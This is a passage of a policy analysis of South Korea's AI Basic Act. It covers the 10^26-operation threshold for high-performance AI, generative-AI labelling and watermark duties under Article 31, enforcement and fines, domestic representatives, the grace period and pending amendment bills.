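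### High-performance AI and the 10^26 threshold

Article 32 requires the operator of high-performance AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The operator must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

The Enforcement Decree sets three conditions, and BSA's comments on the *Draft Notice on Methods of Fulfilling AI Safety Duties* (2026) stress that a system must meet all of them. BSA is an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. The conditions are:

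- training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total
- the system uses the most advanced AI technology
- it risks a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of these operations used in training. Some English summaries, including the Stimson Center's, wrongly describe it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed.

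The usual way to estimate the total number of operations used in training is to multiply the number of a model's parameters, the values that training adjusts, by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make the model's prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct it.

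| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Reaches 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |

A model with one trillion parameters therefore reaches the threshold when it is trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens. The last row shows a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which each token passes through only part of the model. Such a model could have a trillion parameters in total and still use only 6% of the computing needed to reach the threshold.

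The estimate covers one main training run, but the ministry's draft notice would count all computing related to training, such as preparing data and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Operators could leave out computing that did not materially improve performance.

The draft would also impose all the duties on any operator whose "substantial" change turned a model into high-performance AI. BSA objects that a business fine-tuning someone else's model cannot assess risks from the original training, because it does not have the data or test results. The original developer would have no duties if its own model was below the threshold.

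BSA is right that this would divide responsibility badly, but the case should be rare. To push the model in the first row over the threshold, a business would have to train it on about 1.7 trillion more tokens, adding 10^25 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

BSA also criticises the draft's deadlines for reporting safety incidents. An operator would have 24 hours from learning of an incident to report it. It would then have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days to report the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat. By BSA's account, the EU generally allows 15 days for a first report of a serious incident involving a high-risk system, with shorter limits for the worst cases. A one-day alert seems reasonable for a system that could cause widespread harm, if the ministry defines an incident clearly, but a full account of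 the cause within 15 days is much harder to produce.

The ministry has said no model qualified when the act took effect. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in South Korea or abroad had reached 10^26 operations, though the government expected some to do so. Jie reported in January 2026 that the government still knew of no model anywhere that met the criteria. These statements are hard for outsiders to check because developers often keep their training figures private. They also do not cover models released later in 2026. Even a model well above 10^26 operations could fall outside Article 32 if the ministry decided it failed one of the other two conditions.

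### Is computing power a good measure of risk?

ITIF wants the Assembly to remove the threshold. It argues mainly that the amount of computing used to develop a model is a poor predictor of what the model can do or what harm it will cause. A threshold set for language models could miss a powerful vision model that needed less computing. A little fine-tuning can make a model much more dangerous while adding almost nothing to the total computing used. As chips and training methods improve, developers will also be able to build equally capable models that fall below the threshold. ITIF wants the Korea AISI to test models after release and publish its findings.

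The case for a threshold is mostly practical. A developer can estimate the total computing power before training begins and so know early whether to prepare. A number is also much less open to argument than whether an effect is "significant", and the threshold spares small companies, which cannot afford training on this scale. Article 32 also requires work on risks before release, earlier than ITIF's tests would begin.

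Computing power is therefore a reasonable first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. The weakness of the Korean rule is that a model's danger counts only if the model reaches the computing threshold. Article 32 would not cover a small model that was unusually good at helping people design a pathogen, however clear the evidence of danger. IAPP criticises the threshold as too high, the opposite of ITIF's criticism, but lowering it would not solve this problem. It would be better to keep the threshold and also apply the duties to models below it that do badly in safety tests.

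### Bills to change the categories

Several of the nine bills that Assembly members introduced between late June and early August 2026 would change these categories. Ahn Se-jun reported on 7 August that seven of the nine were with the science committee and two were still in public notice.

Kim Seong-won's bill on state designation of high-risk models comes closest to providing that second route. The government could designate a model because of the danger it posed, even if the model had not reached 10^26 operations and nobody was using it in a listed area. The bill's usefulness would depend on what evidence the government needed and whether the Korea AISI could supply it.

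Kim Hyun, who had defended the act's text before the judiciary committee in 2024, introduced a bill on AI agents with eleven colleagues on 25 June. It would require operators to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. This would fill a gap, since an agent that books travel or moves files can do damage even if it is neither high-impact nor high-performance AI.

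At the November seminar, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said that the act also does too little to divide responsibility for an agent's mistakes between its developers and the businesses that run it. Jung wanted records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, and a list of actions that a person must approve first. Checking an agent only after it had finished might be too late to prevent harm, but requiring approval for every step would leave little reason to use one. Jung also warned against adding rules before the government had studied their costs and benefits.

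The third bill, from Jeon Jong-deok of the small left-wing Progressive Party and ten others, would extend high-impact AI to systems that significantly influence job placement, task allocation and personnel management, including for people who provide labour without being employees. It would amend the act itself, as Seon recommends, to settle Kang's question about staff decisions beyond hiring. It would not help the loan applicant whose bank built its own system, because it would change the list of high-impact areas but not the definition of an operator.

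## Labels for generative AI, and how the act is enforced

Most companies affected by the AI Basic Act will be affected through Article 31, which deals with transparency. Few of them offer high-impact AI, and fewer still could train a model with 10^26 operations. But the article also covers generative AI, which produces text, sound, images or other output by imitating the structure and features of its input data. Any business that offers a chatbot or an image generator in South Korea therefore has duties under Article 31. This includes foreign businesses, because the act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users.

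### What Article 31 requires

Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, translates the article, which contains three separate duties:

| Duty | When it applies | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | A product or service uses high-impact or generative AI | Tell users beforehand that it runs on such AI |
| Marking | A service supplies output from generative AI | Indicate that generative AI produced the output |
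| Clear disclosure | The output is synthetic sound, images or video that is hard to tell from the real thing | Tell users, or mark the output, in a way they will clearly recognise |

A realistic fake video, or deepfake, falls under both of the last two duties. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, attributes this overlap to a drafting error.

An operator can give advance notice in its terms of use, a contract, a manual, the packaging, a message on the screen or a sign on its premises. Park doubts that a general disclosure of this kind satisfies the act, which requires the operator to notify the user in advance. The doubt seems fair, since few people read terms of use. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made exceptions where the use of AI was obvious or purely internal to a business.

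All three duties fall on the operator that finally supplies the AI product or service to the user, as Shin & Kim explain. OpenAI has these duties for ChatGPT, and so does a company that builds a writing service on someone else's model. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is only a user and has none of them. A film producer who buys in AI effects has none either, nor does the streaming platform that shows the film. The ministry's guidelines are not entirely consistent on this point. In one example, about software that makes actors look younger, both the software's developer and the company that sells the service to film-makers have transparency duties.

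The word "user" causes a bigger problem. Park describes a developer that makes hiring software, a reseller that sells it, a company that uses it to recruit, and a job applicant. Under the ministry's guidelines the recruiting company is the user, so the reseller must tell the company about the AI, even though the company knows what it has bought and can protect itself by contract. Nobody has to tell the applicant, who is in much the same position as someone seeking a loan from a bank that built its own scoring system. Park is surely right to argue that a law about risk should protect everyone a system may affect, as environmental law does.

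### Visible and machine-readable marks

Visible or audible marks include logos, captions and spoken announcements. Machine-readable marks, which only software can detect, may be patterns hidden in the pixels or sound (digital watermarks) or information stored in the file alongside the content (metadata).

The operator can choose either kind of mark for ordinary output. If it chooses a machine-readable mark, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. Both the Enforcement Decree and the ministry's guideline contain this condition. Park reports that the chair of the National Assembly's science committee directed the ministry to put it in the decree.

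The guideline is more relaxed about output that stays inside a service. A chatbot can show a logo or an opening message. A voice assistant that the user calls up does not have to repeat the notice with every answer, and a game can put the label in a character's name. Once a user can download or share the output, the operator has to mark the output itself:

- text: a header or metadata, or a comment in the case of computer code
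- images: a visible logo, or a watermark or metadata
- video: a logo on part of the screen or a notice at the start, or a watermark or metadata
- sound: a short announcement at the start, or an inaudible watermark or metadata.

Deepfakes need a mark that people can perceive, and in a video the logo must normally stay on screen throughout the AI-generated part. Artistic works have more freedom, so a film can avoid spoiling a scene by putting its notice before or after the main content or by using an invisible mark. The operator must also consider its main users' age and their physical and social circumstances. The decree's wording is looser than the guideline's, since it would accept a mark that users can easily check with software.

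### One picture, from the developer to a repost

Suppose an American company develops an image model and a Korean company builds a photo app on it. A user asks the app for a realistic picture of a flooded Seoul subway station and downloads the result.

The American company does not supply the picture to the user, so on the ministry's main reading it has no duty to mark the picture. The app must tell the user beforehand that it uses generative AI. While the picture is only on the app's screen, a label in the interface is enough. Because the picture looks real, the app must put a visible mark on the downloaded copy. If the user had asked for a cartoon, an invisible watermark and one notice at the time of download would have been enough.

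The user then crops out the mark and posts the picture on a social network. The act does not forbid this, because the user is not an AI business operator, and Shin & Kim find no legal basis for directly penalising someone who removes a mark. The social network probably has no duty under Article 31 either, since it only carries the picture. The user, who already knew that AI had made the picture, has been told so at least twice, but people who might mistake it for news now see no label.

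A bill to amend a separate law on information networks would require people who post such material to label it. Park thinks end users are responsible for most deepfakes, so the act does not cover the people it is most important to regulate.

### The dispute over labels

Park argues that visible marks are easy to remove by cropping a picture or trimming a clip. A machine-readable mark can be harder to remove, but it helps only if platforms and other distributors agree on technical specifications and build tools to detect it. Labels will do little against someone who sets out to deceive, and they may even make an unmarked fake look more genuine. They are still worth having because many other people pass on files unaltered, with the mark intact.

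Companies also complain that invisible marks are hardly worth using if they have to give a notice as well. Park sees no good reason to force a notice on people who already know they are using AI. Adding one line of text at download is a small burden, but the objection is sound, because the notice reaches only the person who made the picture and not the people who see it later.

A more practical dispute is about who should apply the marks. A legal expert told Cho that it would be more efficient to put the duty on model developers, which have the technical means to apply invisible marks. A single watermark built into a model could cover every app that uses the model. The EU already makes providers responsible for watermarks and the businesses that deploy AI responsible for labels. However, the company running the app deals with the user and knows whether a picture is about to leave the service.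 Some developers also let anyone download and modify their models, and a person running such a model could switch off the watermark.

Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party introduced a bill on 26 July 2026 that would divide the labelling duty. Developers would apply machine-readable marks, and the services built on their models would apply marks that users can recognise, according to Ahn Se-jun. In late September, a bill dividing the duty this way was before the science committee. This is the best of the proposals because each company would do the part it can, and the machine-readable mark might survive if a user crops out the visible one.

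On 8 July, Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and sixteen others proposed a different change, a bill to exempt AI that only assists with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background. BSA, the software industry group, had asked in 2025 for minor modifications to be exempted. Colour correction is easy to exempt, but a new background can make a politician appear to be at a protest he never attended. A better test would be whether an edit changes what the picture appears to show.

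ITIF criticises both labelling and the duties on high-impact AI as paperwork that does little for accountability. Companies find the labelling rules confusing, since transparency accounted for 212 of the support desk's 461 queries. The number is high partly because Article 31 covers more businesses than the rest of the act.

### Investigations, orders and fines

Under Article 40, the science ministry can investigate a possible violation after discovering it or receiving a report or complaint. If the ministry confirms the violation, it can order the operator to stop or correct it, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The draft decree allowed the ministry to skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence or if the complaint had an improper purpose.

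The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. It is an administrative fine, so no criminal conviction is needed. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells AI training, lists the three breaches that carry it:

- failing to give users advance notice of high-impact or generative AI
- failing to name a domestic representative
- failing to obey an order from the ministry.

For other breaches, the ministry must first issue an order, and it can fine the operator only for ignoring it. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) confirms this for the duties on high-impact AI. A generative AI app can therefore face a fine at once for leaving a sentence out of its terms of use, but gets a chance to correct the problem first if it releases unmarked deepfakes. This is rather odd, because releasing unmarked deepfakes is the more harmful breach and ought to carry the direct fine.

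#### The domestic representative

The ministry cannot easily investigate a company with no presence in South Korea. Article 36 therefore requires large foreign operators without an address or office in the country to name a domestic representative, and to report the appointment to the ministry. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, gives the decree's thresholds. A foreign operator has to name a representative if it meets any one of them:

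- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for failing to obey an order under the act.

The representative's tasks include supporting the measures required for high-impact AI, and the law treats the representative's violations as the foreign company's own. When the ministry presented its plans in September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* said the requirement would probably cover both companies.

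The last threshold was stricter in the draft, which would have covered a company that the ministry had asked for documents after an incident involving its AI. The final version covers a company only after it has disobeyed an order and been fined, so it will rarely apply while the ministry is holding back fines.

For a foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of that revenue. Appointing a representative could easily cost more. Large companies will probably comply because they want good relations with the government, or because an order could force them to change a service.

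### The decree and the grace period

The ministry began work on the Enforcement Decree in January 2025, when it set up a group of about 80 experts. It assigned the guidelines to several state bodies and a standards association, with the Korea AISI drafting the one on high-performance AI. In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on the Assembly's science committee, and thirteen colleagues proposed a bill to postpone the act by three years. The bill got too little support in the committee, and the National Human Rights Commission opposed any delay.

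The ministry published its drafts on 17 September and held a formal consultation on the decree from 12 November to 22 December. It described its approach as "promoting rather than regulating". The government issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, a day before the act took effect, so companies saw the final rules on marking in the same week that they had to start following them. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the transparency guideline had changed more than any other since September, and mentions that output inside a service is treated separately from output that leaves it.

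This makes the grace period easier to defend. The ministry said it would suspend fines and investigations for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious harm, such as a death or a human rights violation. According to Shin & Kim, the suspension also covers orders to correct a violation. Companies still have their legal duties during this time, and the ministry has offered them advice through the support desk, which a software industry association runs. The ministry also planned to help with the costs of certification and impact assessments.

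Ahn Se-jun's account of the act in August 2026 describes many proposed amendments but no order or fine. This is only weak evidence that the ministry has issued none, though the grace period gives reason to expect none. Ordinary fines can start on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and quite possibly later, because the ministry announced the grace period while still consulting on its length.

Industry has mostly welcomed the delay and would like more certainty about what comes after it. Park reports that Naver, Kakao and other Korean platforms support the act's help for industry but worry about its duties. Start-ups, he reports, say they are unprepared and find the burden too heavy. Half a year after the act took effect, Edaily found that companies were still concerned about the criteria for high-impact AI. In its action plan, the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that replaced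 Yoon's AI committee, said that the act's regulatory provisions lack clarity and enforceability and that developers should have had more time to prepare. The committee considered postponing the act but settled for amendments after it took effect, which it called "second-best". Park was a member of the committee and helped shape this part of the plan, so his criticism and the committee's are not independent.

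Civil society groups have nearly the opposite objection. The day after the act took effect, four of them, including the lawyers' group Minbyun and the Digital Justice Network, said the law ignored citizens' safety and human rights. They want an EU-style law that bans some uses of AI. In their view, the grace period further weakens a law that already protects too few people.

The ministry was right to delay fines for rules it had only just finished, but suspending most investigations too was much less sensible. The act's procedure is already lenient, since most violations lead to an order before any fine. The ministry could have spent 2026 checking whether popular apps mark their output and telling developers what to fix. It would then know which rules work before it fines anyone. Instead, it will have to rely mainly on the questions companies choose to ask the support desk.

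### The amendments so far

The Assembly amended the act at the end of December 2025, before it took effect, and the government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026. The parts on the National AI Strategy Committee and on support for skilled workers applied from 22 January. The rest followed on 21 July, including a requirement that public bodies consider AI products first when they buy, and support for people who have difficulty using AI. According to Shin & Kim's summary, a draft decree from May counted jobseekers, farmers, women returning to work and employees of small firms outside the capital region among these people. DLA Piper adds that the amendment defined training data and gave AI research institutes a legal basis. The contents list of the amended act, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), also includes an article on support for the cost of using AI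 services.

Another amendment passed in October 2026. According to Lee Kyung-tae's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes* (2026), written for the news agency Newspim, it requires training data from government-funded projects to be available through AI Hub, a state data platform. It also provides for a single service where developers can look up what public and private data exist and who holds them. Both amendments mainly promote the use and development of AI. The changes that companies and civil society groups want in the regulatory articles are still bills.

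On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for future laws on AI. Under these principles, ministries should first consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law, and write a new law only if an amendment is not enough, Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *Amend Existing Laws First*. The committee was responding to a sharp rise in bills mentioning AI. Members and the government had introduced 477 in the 29 months since the current Assembly opened, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years.

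The principles allow for some new laws, first for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act exempts. The government is thus taking up Yoo's suggestion of a separate defence law nearly two years after he made it. Data centres may also get their own law if speed matters for industry. For businesses, the committee wants clearer rules rather than more duties. It would still support quick legislation if AI misuse threatened lives or fundamental rights and existing laws could not deal with it.

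The committee will check whether ministries follow the principles, but members of the Assembly can still propose any bill they like. The labelling bills fit the principles well, since Ahn Cheol-soo's and Kim Woo-young's would amend the AI Basic Act and the one on people who post would amend the law on information networks. A rule requiring recruiters and banks to tell people that AI had assessed them would fit less well, because it would give many businesses a new duty.
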